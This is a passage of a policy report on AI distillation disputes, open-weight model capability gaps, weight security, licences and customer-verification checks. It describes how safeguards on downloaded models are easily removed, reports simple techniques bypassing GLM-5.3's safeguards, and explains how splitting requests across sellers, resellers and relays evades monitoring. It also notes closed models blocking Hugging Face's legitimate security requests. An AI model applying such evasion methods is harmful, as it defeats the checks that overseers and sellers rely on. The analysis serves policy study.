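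Some of the dates are also puzzling. The agencies date R1 to early 2025 and list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. DeepSeek could have used it for a later version of V3, such as V3.2, but not for the original R1.

The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development rather than a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the number of questions a company asks doesn't show how much its model improved. The best test would be to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, and only the companies could do that.

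China's Commerce Ministry dismissed the accusations as groundless and called distillation a common practice that American companies use too. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press story, also reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI didn't immediately respond to a request for comment. Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP, whose story The Straits Times published as *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The state-run Global Times quotes the ministry as saying the claims also lack a legal basis (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li, 2026).

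The ministry accuses Washington of double standards, and critics outside China have made a similar complaint about the American developers. Computer Weekly notes that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books in Claude's training data. These criticisms are relevant to who is entitled to complain about the distillation, but not to whether it happened or how well it worked.

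### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion weights and beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks but trailed Fable 5. A week after the release, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Fable 5.

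A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that for the accusation to be true, the company would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days, because Fable 5 became public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him and reports that several AI experts criticised the accusation for lacking evidence. Some also argued that a model's output has no copyright.

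Xian's dates omit an earlier period when people could use Fable 5. The Atlantic Council explains that Anthropic suspended access in June and restored it on July 1. Moonshot also could have added answers from Fable 5 in a late round of fine-tuning, without training K3 from scratch. Still, a few weeks is very short for collecting the data, training on it and testing the result. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3.

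There is better evidence that K3 learned from some version of Claude. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. Lambert attributes this kind of error to training on another model's text, because the student picks up phrases that appear regularly in it. The text could have come from older Claude models. Anthropic had counted 3.4 million exchanges with Moonshot by February, before Fable 5 was released, and the three agencies list five earlier Claude models among Moonshot's teachers. Some of the text could also have come from Claude's answers on public websites. The fact that K3 calls itself Claude therefore can't confirm the accusation about Fable 5, and Xian's reply doesn't rule out distillation from earlier Claude models.

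### What the student's owner must already have

Copied answers mostly help at the start of post-training. Lambert thinks they are most useful when a developer moves into a new area, such as difficult physics questions, where American models are far ahead. The developer first fine-tunes its model on worked answers from a frontier model. It then still has to produce and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

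A teacher can't supply the attempts used in reinforcement learning, because they have to be the student's own. Generating them takes most of the computing power. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that the biggest improvements now come from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked reasoning to start from. This was less efficient and the model behaved a little oddly, but it worked. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that trains on the outputs of other models, so Beren has experience of the method but also some interest in defending it.

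Outputs can still help with reinforcement learning indirectly. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and that developers also use frontier models to generate tasks. Lambert replies that there were few samples and that using a model as expensive as Fable 5 to grade answers throughout training would cost too much.

Choosing a teacher is difficult too. Researchers have often found that adding a particular teacher's answers makes the student worse, Lambert writes in Interconnects, and the best teacher is often a smaller model rather than the strongest one available. A buyer who collects answers from the five most capable models may therefore get a worse student than one who spends months testing combinations, which takes computing power and skilled staff.

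If the accused companies lost access to American models, they could pay human experts to write worked answers, as American developers already do. Beren thinks they prefer models because models are much cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, worst for independent developers and milder for large technology companies with plenty of their own data. None of this contradicts Anthropic's claim that distillation saves time and money, since it can do so even for companies that could manage without it.

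Thinking Machines, an American developer, is an example that involves no allegation of wrongdoing. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, it pre-trained its model Inkling independently, then used answers from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 to start the fine-tuning. Those answers helped Inkling learn how to respond, but Inkling's broad knowledge came from the pre-training that Thinking Machines had already paid for.

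A smaller buyer could skip the pre-training by using an open-weight model as the student. It would then have a general model before collecting any answers from the teachers, so the advantage test would measure only what the teachers added. Distillation can therefore pass skills to an organisation that already has a general model or can build one, but it doesn't create a general model from nothing.

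The successful experiments also don't show that narrow teachers would be enough. Liang and colleagues' specialists were all tuned versions of one general model, and their student already scored 95% as high as the specialists before it learned anything from them. An untrained network that learned only from a chess program and a protein-structure predictor could at best pick good moves and predict the shapes of molecules. It couldn't learn English, because neither teacher's outputs contain any.

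## What does having the weights allow that renting access does not?

Merging models requires their weights, while orchestration and distillation can work through hosted access. The seller also keeps more control when renting access than when handing over the weights.

| | With the weights | With hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer can run the model privately | Yes, given enough hardware | No |
| Buyer can retrain it | Yes | Only if the seller offers tuning |
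| Buyer can keep it for good | Yes | No |
| Seller can log requests | No | Yes |
| Seller can limit use | Only through the licence | Yes, with filters and account limits |
| Seller can update the model | Only by releasing a new version | Yes, at any time |
| Seller can revoke access | No | Yes |
| Merging | Possible if the models share a base | Impossible |
| Orchestration | Possible | Possible until the seller ends access |
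| Distillation | From text or full probabilities | Usually from text only |

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a released model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but whoever has the weights can often reverse that training easily.

The seller's limits can also hinder legitimate users. When hackers attacked Hugging Face in 2026, the company tried to use closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It then used GLM, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI (known outside China as Z.AI). *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese @IT article about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports the case.

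Many people use open-weight models without downloading them. Firms such as Together AI and Fireworks run the models for customers, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. These hosts can log customers' requests or close their accounts. But a customer who loses an account can switch to another host or download the weights, so no single company can take the model away.

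Running the largest models privately takes a lot of hardware. The 2.8 trillion weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, so just holding them in memory would take 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most buyers would have to rent the hardware. Its owner can also close a buyer's account, but the buyer can take the weights elsewhere.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

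Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with the closed frontier on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. On average, the open-weight model was four months behind, or eight points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier comparison, covering January 2023 to October 2025, the average lag was three months.

The four-month figure comes from a lenient test. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The gap is six months if the open-weight model's main score has to be higher. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones.

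CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found a larger gap using its own combined measure. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

The newest figures are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index designed for comparisons over time. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

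Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. This lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so measuring it on release day makes open-weight models look more current than they usually are.

Cybersecurity deserves separate figures because a few months could matter a great deal there. In July 2026, AISI reported a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

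AISI's range describes GLM-5.2 better than it describes DeepSeek V4 Pro, the other model AISI tested. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, though significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

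TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has since completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the evaluators gave the model its initial access. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still placed Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent closed models. In October, Epoch AI researcher Alexander Barry put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

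| Source | Open-weight model | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General ability | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
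| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | General ability | 177 days |

These estimates use different tests and different definitions of catching up, so they can't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the gap could widen to nine months if Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and to American models they can distil. That may happen, but Raschka's figures don't show it yet, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier on release than Kimi K3, which was 95 days behind.

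All of the comparisons also leave out models that developers keep to themselves, so the gap between what anyone can download and what the leading companies have internally is probably larger than the comparisons show.

### What is left to assemble

Under the advantage test, assembling narrow models matters only if the result outperforms the best general model the buyer can download or has a skill that model lacks.

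A composite built only from open-weight parts would probably include Kimi K3.1 Pro and would have to beat it, which would be hard. Sakana AI's Fugu-Ultra had frontier models to work with, and it beat the best of its named workers by an average of only about 1.5 points per benchmark. A buyer could also give the downloaded model more computing power for each question, which requires no second model. Goemans and colleagues argue that this narrows the gap between open-weight and closed models.

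Any lead would also be temporary. Suppose a team spends four months building a composite that equals the current closed frontier. If open-weight models stay three to seven months behind that frontier, an ordinary one may by then be about as good as the composite or within a few months of matching it. The team would be ahead only briefly unless it kept improving the composite.

Dangerous skills can also become available without any assembly. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyber exploits by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build them too. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with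 GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, and has an interest in the comparison. Having the same kind of skill also doesn't mean GLM-5.3 is equally good at it.

There is independent evidence that GLM-5.3 is capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which Epoch had the model study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Someone who wants this ability has no reason to collect narrow models.

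Assembly has better prospects where the developer of the downloadable model lacked the specialised data, as with FlexOlmo's modules. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. In such cases the buyer would need only the general model and one good specialist model, a much smaller project than building general ability out of narrow models.

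A composite has more room to improve on a single model when the user has only one consumer graphics card, because the single model they can run is weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for such a card match frontier performance within a year or less. The user could store ten small specialists on a disk and have a router load whichever one a question needs.

### Keeping closed weights closed

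The most capable models are closed, so a buyer who stole one, or bought a stolen copy, could skip assembly. Developers try to prevent this by limiting which employees and programs can read the weights, and by encrypting the stored files. Ordinary encryption helps less while the model is running, because the chips need the decrypted weights to calculate an answer.

Another defence is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Anthropic announced such limits in 2025. At one megabyte per second, a 2.8-terabyte file would take about 32 days to copy, which gives the security team time to notice. The same connection could carry more than 100 long text answers every second, so such a limit can make theft very slow without affecting customers.

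Governments have mostly left the details of securing weights to developers. California requires large developers to publish a description of how they secure unreleased weights. The Manhattan Institute reports that the leading companies want Congress to exempt them from some antitrust rules so they can work together against theft and distillation. It proposes requiring companies that use the exemption to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Such releases could raise the level of capability that a composite of narrow models has to beat.

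At present these companies don't release even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. A competitor with the weights could train a student model on the teacher's full output probabilities, and the developer couldn't stop it by closing the competitor's account.

Weights can also leak through people who have permission to use them. In 2023, Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Within about two weeks, someone had shared the weights through BitTorrent. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not reach the people who had already downloaded the file.

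A stolen model runs without contact with its developer, so the developer can't stop it by changing passwords or shutting down servers. However, a recognisable stolen model is hard to sell openly and gets no updates, and open-weight models may catch up with it within months. Those months can still be valuable. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. If someone had stolen the weights in the first week, attackers could have started looking for the same vulnerabilities at the same time.

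### What the licences allow

Open-weight developers give up technical control of their models, but most attach a licence. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 let anyone use, change and sell a model as long as they keep the required notices. A buyer can merge models released under these licences without asking permission.

Custom licences limit who may use the model or for what. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. Alibaba released a version of Qwen 3.8-Max with 27 billion weights under the Apache licence, but its licence for the version with 2.4 trillion weights restricts commercial use, according to @IT. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is also stricter than its licence for Kimi K2. If other developers do the same, the best models for building a composite will have the strictest licences.

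Leading closed developers commonly forbid customers to train competing models on a model's answers, which restricts distillation. Open-weight licences can include similar rules. Meta's licence for Llama 3 banned using the outputs to improve other language models. From Llama 3.1 onwards, Meta allowed this, but required anyone who distributed the resulting model to put "Llama" at the start of its name.

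It is unclear how much legal force any of these licences has, because traditional open-source licences rely on copyright. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights, since a program calculates them, even though a person writes the training code. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation asked the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, to approve OpenMDW-1.1, a licence the foundation had designed for AI models. IBM, Nvidia and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence already use it for some of their models.

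### Merging models under different licences

If the licences are valid, a merged model has to comply with all of them. Suppose a buyer merges a model for legal work, whose Apache licence permits commercial use, with a medical model whose licence forbids it. The buyer can't sell the result, because half of it comes from the medical model.

Some merged models cannot lawfully be released because the licences of the original models conflict. For example, one licence might require every modified version to carry exactly the same terms, while another requires different ones. The buyer might still be able to use the merged model privately, depending on the licences' wording.

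Licence conflicts are less common among models that can be merged, because those models usually share a base and its licence applies to all of them. Two specialists made from Llama both come with Meta's terms, whatever their sellers call them. Conflicts come from conditions the sellers added later.

Orchestration leaves each model separate, so the buyer can follow each model's terms when using it. It is less clear whether those terms allow the buyer to train the orchestrator. Sakana AI's systems used the results of the worker models' attempts to learn which worker to choose. Whether this counts as training a competing model on the workers' outputs would depend on the exact wording of each contract.

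Licence terms can easily get lost when people share merged models. On a hub such as Hugging Face, the licence is a label and a text file next to the weights, and the person who uploads a merged model chooses the label. If someone merges twelve public checkpoints and mislabels one of them, everyone who builds on the result may repeat the mistake. The weights don't list which models went into them, so a buyer can trace the original models only if the uploaders recorded them.

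### Against a buyer who ignores the terms

Developers can enforce their terms more easily on hosted models, because they can close accounts. In disputes over distillation, they complain of broken terms of service rather than copyright infringement, partly because the law is uncertain. They also use technical defences, which work even against people who don't care about the contract. Many hide the model's full reasoning from customers, and in October 2026 Anthropic described stronger protections against distillation, Tom's Hardware reports.

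A developer that releases open weights has to discover that someone has broken the licence before it can enforce it. A company can merge several models, offer the result through an API and keep the merged weights private. Customers may notice familiar phrases or mistakes, but such clues are ambiguous, as they were when Kimi K3 called itself Claude.

To enforce a licence, the developer needs someone it can sue. A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, and a buyer who got the file from a third party may never have accepted the original terms. Copyright could cover such a buyer, if it applies to weights, but the developer would still need a court with jurisdiction over the buyer. A licence may also require a user who breaks its terms to delete the model, but nobody can check every disk that might hold a copy.

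Licences therefore work best against companies with something to lose. A large bank or software firm may avoid a model with unclear terms because its customers and auditors will ask about them. An anonymous group or a company with its government's support has less reason to worry. A permissive licence also gives the developer almost nothing to enforce. Someone who merges ten Apache-licensed specialist models and keeps the required notices has complied with every licence, whatever the merged model can do.

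## Can customer checks detect a buyer who uses several sellers?

A developer that sells hosted access can turn away a buyer it distrusts, but only if it knows who the buyer is. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are meant to identify the buyer and whoever controls it. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such checks, but each checks only some of its own customers.

### Identity, region, ownership and use

OpenAI may ask customers to verify a business, a person or both before they can use certain models and features, according to its *API Organization Verification*. A business supplies its legal name, address and official documents, which OpenAI may compare with registration or tax records. A person shows a physical government ID and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. Someone who fails keeps the access they already had, so verification protects only particular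 features. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* also mentions occasional ID checks to confirm that users are eligible.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks for "a few use cases". An outside firm, Persona, collects and stores the ID and selfie. Anthropic began asking some consumers for these in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*.

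Regional bans apply before these checks. Anthropic does not sell to companies based in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledges that some of them got access anyway through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic therefore added an ownership rule. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that the rule excludes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions.

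Developers also monitor what customers do. OpenAI (2026) reported in June that it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that wrote social media posts criticising American data centres. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, but that rule hadn't kept these users out, so the company had to detect them after they had gained access.

### Vetted tiers for cyber work

Security researchers often need a model to do what an attacker would ask for, such as building an exploit to test whether a flaw is real, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers also blocks researchers. In April 2026, OpenAI released a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities. OpenAI planned to admit thousands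 of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

OpenAI now calls its cybersecurity products Daybreak. Anthropic has a comparable scheme, which it describes in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's programme |
|---|---|---|
| First vetted tier | Blue, open to individuals | Defense Access, open to individuals |
| Next tier | Red, for organisations | Red Team Access, for organisations |
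| Most restricted access | GPT-6 Cyber, with separate approval | Specialized Access, with US government involvement in the review |
| Using it to serve outside customers | Not allowed | Requires approval for each service |

Blue users get fewer refusals from some models for work such as malware analysis and incident response. The newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Paying for a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

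Both companies try to stop approved customers from passing on their access. OpenAI bans resale and any use by third parties. Anthropic lets approved security firms apply to work on their clients' systems, but the clients may receive only finished results, such as a report or corrected code. They can't give the model instructions or see its raw output. Anthropic also considers who the work is ultimately for, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

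Anthropic has partly dealt with the problem of split purchases for its own models. A customer in the programme can link accounts at Amazon, Google and Microsoft to one verified profile, so Anthropic can tell that they belong to the same organisation. Anthropic also requires most participants to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. Looking for misuse is harder when another company runs the service. Amazon Bedrock, one of Amazon's channels for selling models, doesn't yet support human review of automated warnings, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to customers with a special exemption. Botcrawl, a technology site, reports that OpenAI may also limit access through third-party platforms because it knows less there about the user and the purpose.

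These tiers are the strongest customer checks in the industry, but each covers only one seller's models. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, their security work and the OpenAI workspace they plan to use, but its list of topics doesn't include restricted models from other developers. A company could get approval from both OpenAI and Anthropic and combine their models without either seller necessarily knowing.

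### The banking parallel

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. They must also add up the transactions they know one customer made in a day, so two $6,000 deposits at different branches of the same bank lead to a report. If the customer uses two different banks instead, neither has to file a report, because neither can see the other's records.

Banking law has ways of narrowing this gap. Splitting up cash to avoid a report is itself a crime, and banks must report suspicious transactions even below $10,000. The reports go to one office at the Treasury, which can compare them. A 2001 law also lets banks share information about suspected money laundering.

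AI sellers have no such office, and nobody has decided what the equivalent of the $10,000 threshold would be. Unlike dollars from different banks, a subscription to a coding model and a licence for a protein-structure predictor can't be added into a total and compared with a threshold.

Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's cyber programme with two other banking practices. Banks learn each customer's normal activity so they can spot anything unusual, and they examine high-risk customers more closely. Both practices work less well when a customer divides the activity between sellers, because each part may look normal.

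For example, a company might rent a coding model from one developer, buy a vulnerability scanner from another and download an open-weight model to direct them both. Neither seller has reason to investigate, because the first knows only that the company writes software and the second knows only that it scans software for flaws. Nobody outside the company knows about the downloaded model.

Even a complete record of a buyer's purchases might not help much, since an ordinary security team's record would look the same. It is normal for a business to use several sellers, unlike splitting a cash deposit, which usually needs some explanation. Customers of Sakana AI's orchestrator, for example, openly use models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

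Suppose sellers pooled their records on a million business customers, 100 of whom were assembling something dangerous. A screening rule that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would produce 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Investigators might be able to handle that many flags if they had a quick second check, but closing every flagged account would mostly hurt innocent customers.

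Detection is easier when all of a buyer's requests go to one seller. Anthropic attributed distillation campaigns to three Chinese developers, who made 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, an average of only about 670 per account. Anthropic could still connect the accounts because it received all the requests. Its Clio system searches for patterns across accounts and conversations, and has found a network that produced search engine spam. But Qian argues in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that misuse would be far harder to recognise if someone deliberately divided it into innocent-looking requests.

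### Resellers hide the final user

Some resellers forward customers' requests through accounts the resellers control. The developer can check the reseller's account but knows nothing about the person who wrote the request. If the developer closes the account, the customer can continue through another one. Qian estimates that a replacement can be running within hours.

This trade is quite open in China. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026), an investigation for the legal publication Lawfare, describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. The regional ban was the check that failed in this case.

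A national total is hard to estimate from that building. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* gives the same figure and attributes it to one occupant of a building with roughly 30 tenants. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* puts the number of resellers in the tens of thousands, but it relays a South Korean newspaper that cited The Information, so the number is at least second-hand. DT Next also reports that some resellers signed business contracts through shell companies outside China. If so, the organisation and ownership checks failed too.

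The best measurements come from the security company Team Cymru, which scanned the internet for relays, the servers that pass on these requests. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans*, reports that Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and that the count later grew to more than 80,000. The study's detailed breakdowns go with the smaller number. Neither number is a count of resellers or customers, since one reseller can run many servers and one server can have many users.

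Nearly all of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two programs by the same developer. That probably made them easier to find and suggests scans would miss resellers who write their own software. The relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so no single host could shut down the trade.

Over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to one cluster of 304 relays at a few US hosting companies. In eight days, they uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than seven. Team Cymru has given the relays' addresses to the affected AI companies, which can now look for accounts that use them.

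The study couldn't establish what people used the relays for. Seventeen of them sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API, uploading 81 gigabytes and downloading 1.4. Team Cymru thought this could fit large-scale automated querying, but it couldn't read the requests or the answers. Coding would also explain the imbalance, because a coding agent sends whole files and long histories and often gets back a few changed lines. At roughly four bytes per token, 1.4 gigabytes of uncompressed text would be at most 350 million tokens. That is useful training data, but far less than the billions of tokens the US agencies alleged.

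Most customers seem to have ordinary reasons for using resellers. Qian lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Lawfare gives a similar list and reports that resellers' prices are 70% to 90% below the official ones. Having so many harmless users makes harmful ones harder to find. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, warns that commercial relays mix traffic from different accounts and cloud platforms, which can hide malicious activity.

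Resellers are also unreliable suppliers for anyone assembling a composite. Qian cites researchers at the German centre CISPA who audited 17 such services and found that many swapped in different models. Models they sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical benchmark, compared with about 84% through Google's own API. A buyer who thinks they have three frontier models might have one cheap model under three names. An orchestrator that learned to rely on a particular worker could then fail for no obvious reason.

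Resellers' records could matter more than the access they sell. A reseller holds every request and answer that passes through its server. Chinese developers told Qian that some resellers sell these records as training data, though nobody has confirmed how common this is or who buys them. A buyer could use the records for distillation without ever having an account with the model's developer, so no customer check would apply.

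### Singapore subsidiaries

Some sales to Chinese companies need no deception. The Financial Times found that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, as the Atlantic Council relates. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military. The list restricts what the Defense Department itself can buy, not who American AI companies can sell to. (How export law treats such remote access is a separate question.)

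The sellers probably knew who these customers were, so a better ID check would not have helped. The gap was in the sellers' rules, which differ. Google allows customers in Singapore and Hong Kong as long as they don't use its models for distillation. OpenAI restricts access in China and Hong Kong but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it thinks it can enforce its protections. Anthropic's ownership rule would exclude a subsidiary with a majority Chinese owner wherever it operated.

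A buyer refused by Anthropic could therefore still build an orchestrated system from OpenAI's and Google's models. Even the strictest seller can block access only to its own models. In June 2026, OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation, but the suspension didn't apply at Google.

### What sellers would have to share

To recognise one buyer across several sellers, someone would need to collect at least the following:

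- an identifier that works across sellers, such as a company registration number, together with the names of the company's owners
- which models the buyer has, at what level of access, and how much it uses them
- any warnings from each seller's monitoring
- the same information about customers who buy through a cloud provider or reseller

Sellers who share customer records would also need a rule for which combinations of models deserve attention. Without one, they would mainly learn that many companies use many models.

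Privacy is an objection to sellers sharing customers' identity data. Anthropic tells customers that this data stays between them, Anthropic and its fraud-prevention partners unless a valid legal process requires disclosure. It would have to change that promise before giving the data to other sellers. Cryptographic methods can let two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. That would help with a known suspect, but it would still expose many ordinary customers who use both companies.

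Sharing customer records also creates problems for competition. A list of who buys from Anthropic, and how much, would be valuable to OpenAI's sales team. If the leading developers all refused a customer because of shared records, that customer might be unable to buy elsewhere and could accuse them of illegal coordination. The antitrust exemption the companies want from Congress might cover such refusals if they were aimed at theft or distillation.

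An independent body could hold the records so that competitors never saw them. A government agency could do this too, as the Treasury does with bank reports, but it would then know a great deal about what companies and individuals do with AI.

In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This could help one developer warn another about a known attacker. But it is much less than a joint record of purchases, and most sellers of narrow models don't belong to the forum.

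### Proposals in the United States

The government's main attempt to require KYC checks concerned cloud computing. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The proposal was based on presidential orders from 2021 and 2023, with the reporting requirement coming from the 2023 order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, when the department had still not issued a final rule.

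Such a rule would work better against some routes than others. Distilling several teachers into a large student takes a lot of computing power, so a cloud provider could detect it. Merging takes very little, and an orchestrator can run on a small machine while other companies run the models. The US House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party makes a stronger case for cloud checks as a limit on Chinese developers. It says China depends on foreign cloud computing because its own chips are weaker, and that America has not made full use of this dependence because of gaps in policy and enforcement.

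The Atlantic Council wants access to models to come with "Know Your Vendor" duties and disclosure of the real owners along the whole chain of resellers and business customers. It bases this on its research into commercial spyware, where companies set up subsidiaries in other countries to get around restrictions. The Israeli firm QuaDream, for example, used a foreign subsidiary to reach European customers after export controls restricted it. The Atlantic Council also wants the government to track executives and owners, since they often reappear at new companies.

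These duties would address the hidden owner and the hidden final user, but a seller might still not learn what the customer had bought from another seller. The duties are a think tank's recommendations, and for now developers mostly decide for themselves how closely to check customers.

According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, a White House memorandum of April 23, 2026 accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. It previewed steps to help American companies defend themselves and hold those entities accountable. Qian criticizes the memorandum for treating proxy accounts as something a few Chinese developers set up for distillation, when they belong to a much larger market with many kinds of customers. Measures against those developers alone would leave most of that market in place.

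Sanctions are another possibility. The Atlantic Council reports that in July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property that could lead to sanctions. Feldman argues that Washington already has the tools to go after resellers. The government's powers over the models themselves are less certain, according to a Harvard Law Review essay, which concluded that no single legal regime, including sanctions law, squarely supported the directive that had restricted Anthropic's models in June.

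Sanctioning a reseller would probably be simpler, because the government would be targeting a company or person instead of a model. American hosting companies, including those in Team Cymru's study, would have to drop a sanctioned customer if they recognised it. But a small reseller can start again under a new name, and most of its customers are in China, where American sanctions have little direct effect.

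### The case against wider checks

Small sellers would find customer checks hardest to afford. Anthropic has staff to review applications and aims to respond within seven business days, but a university laboratory that publishes a biological model for free has nobody to review them. Few biological AI tools have any safeguards now, so a duty to verify every user might lead some researchers to stop publishing theirs. A law that exempted these researchers would leave out many of the narrow models that a buyer could most easily combine.

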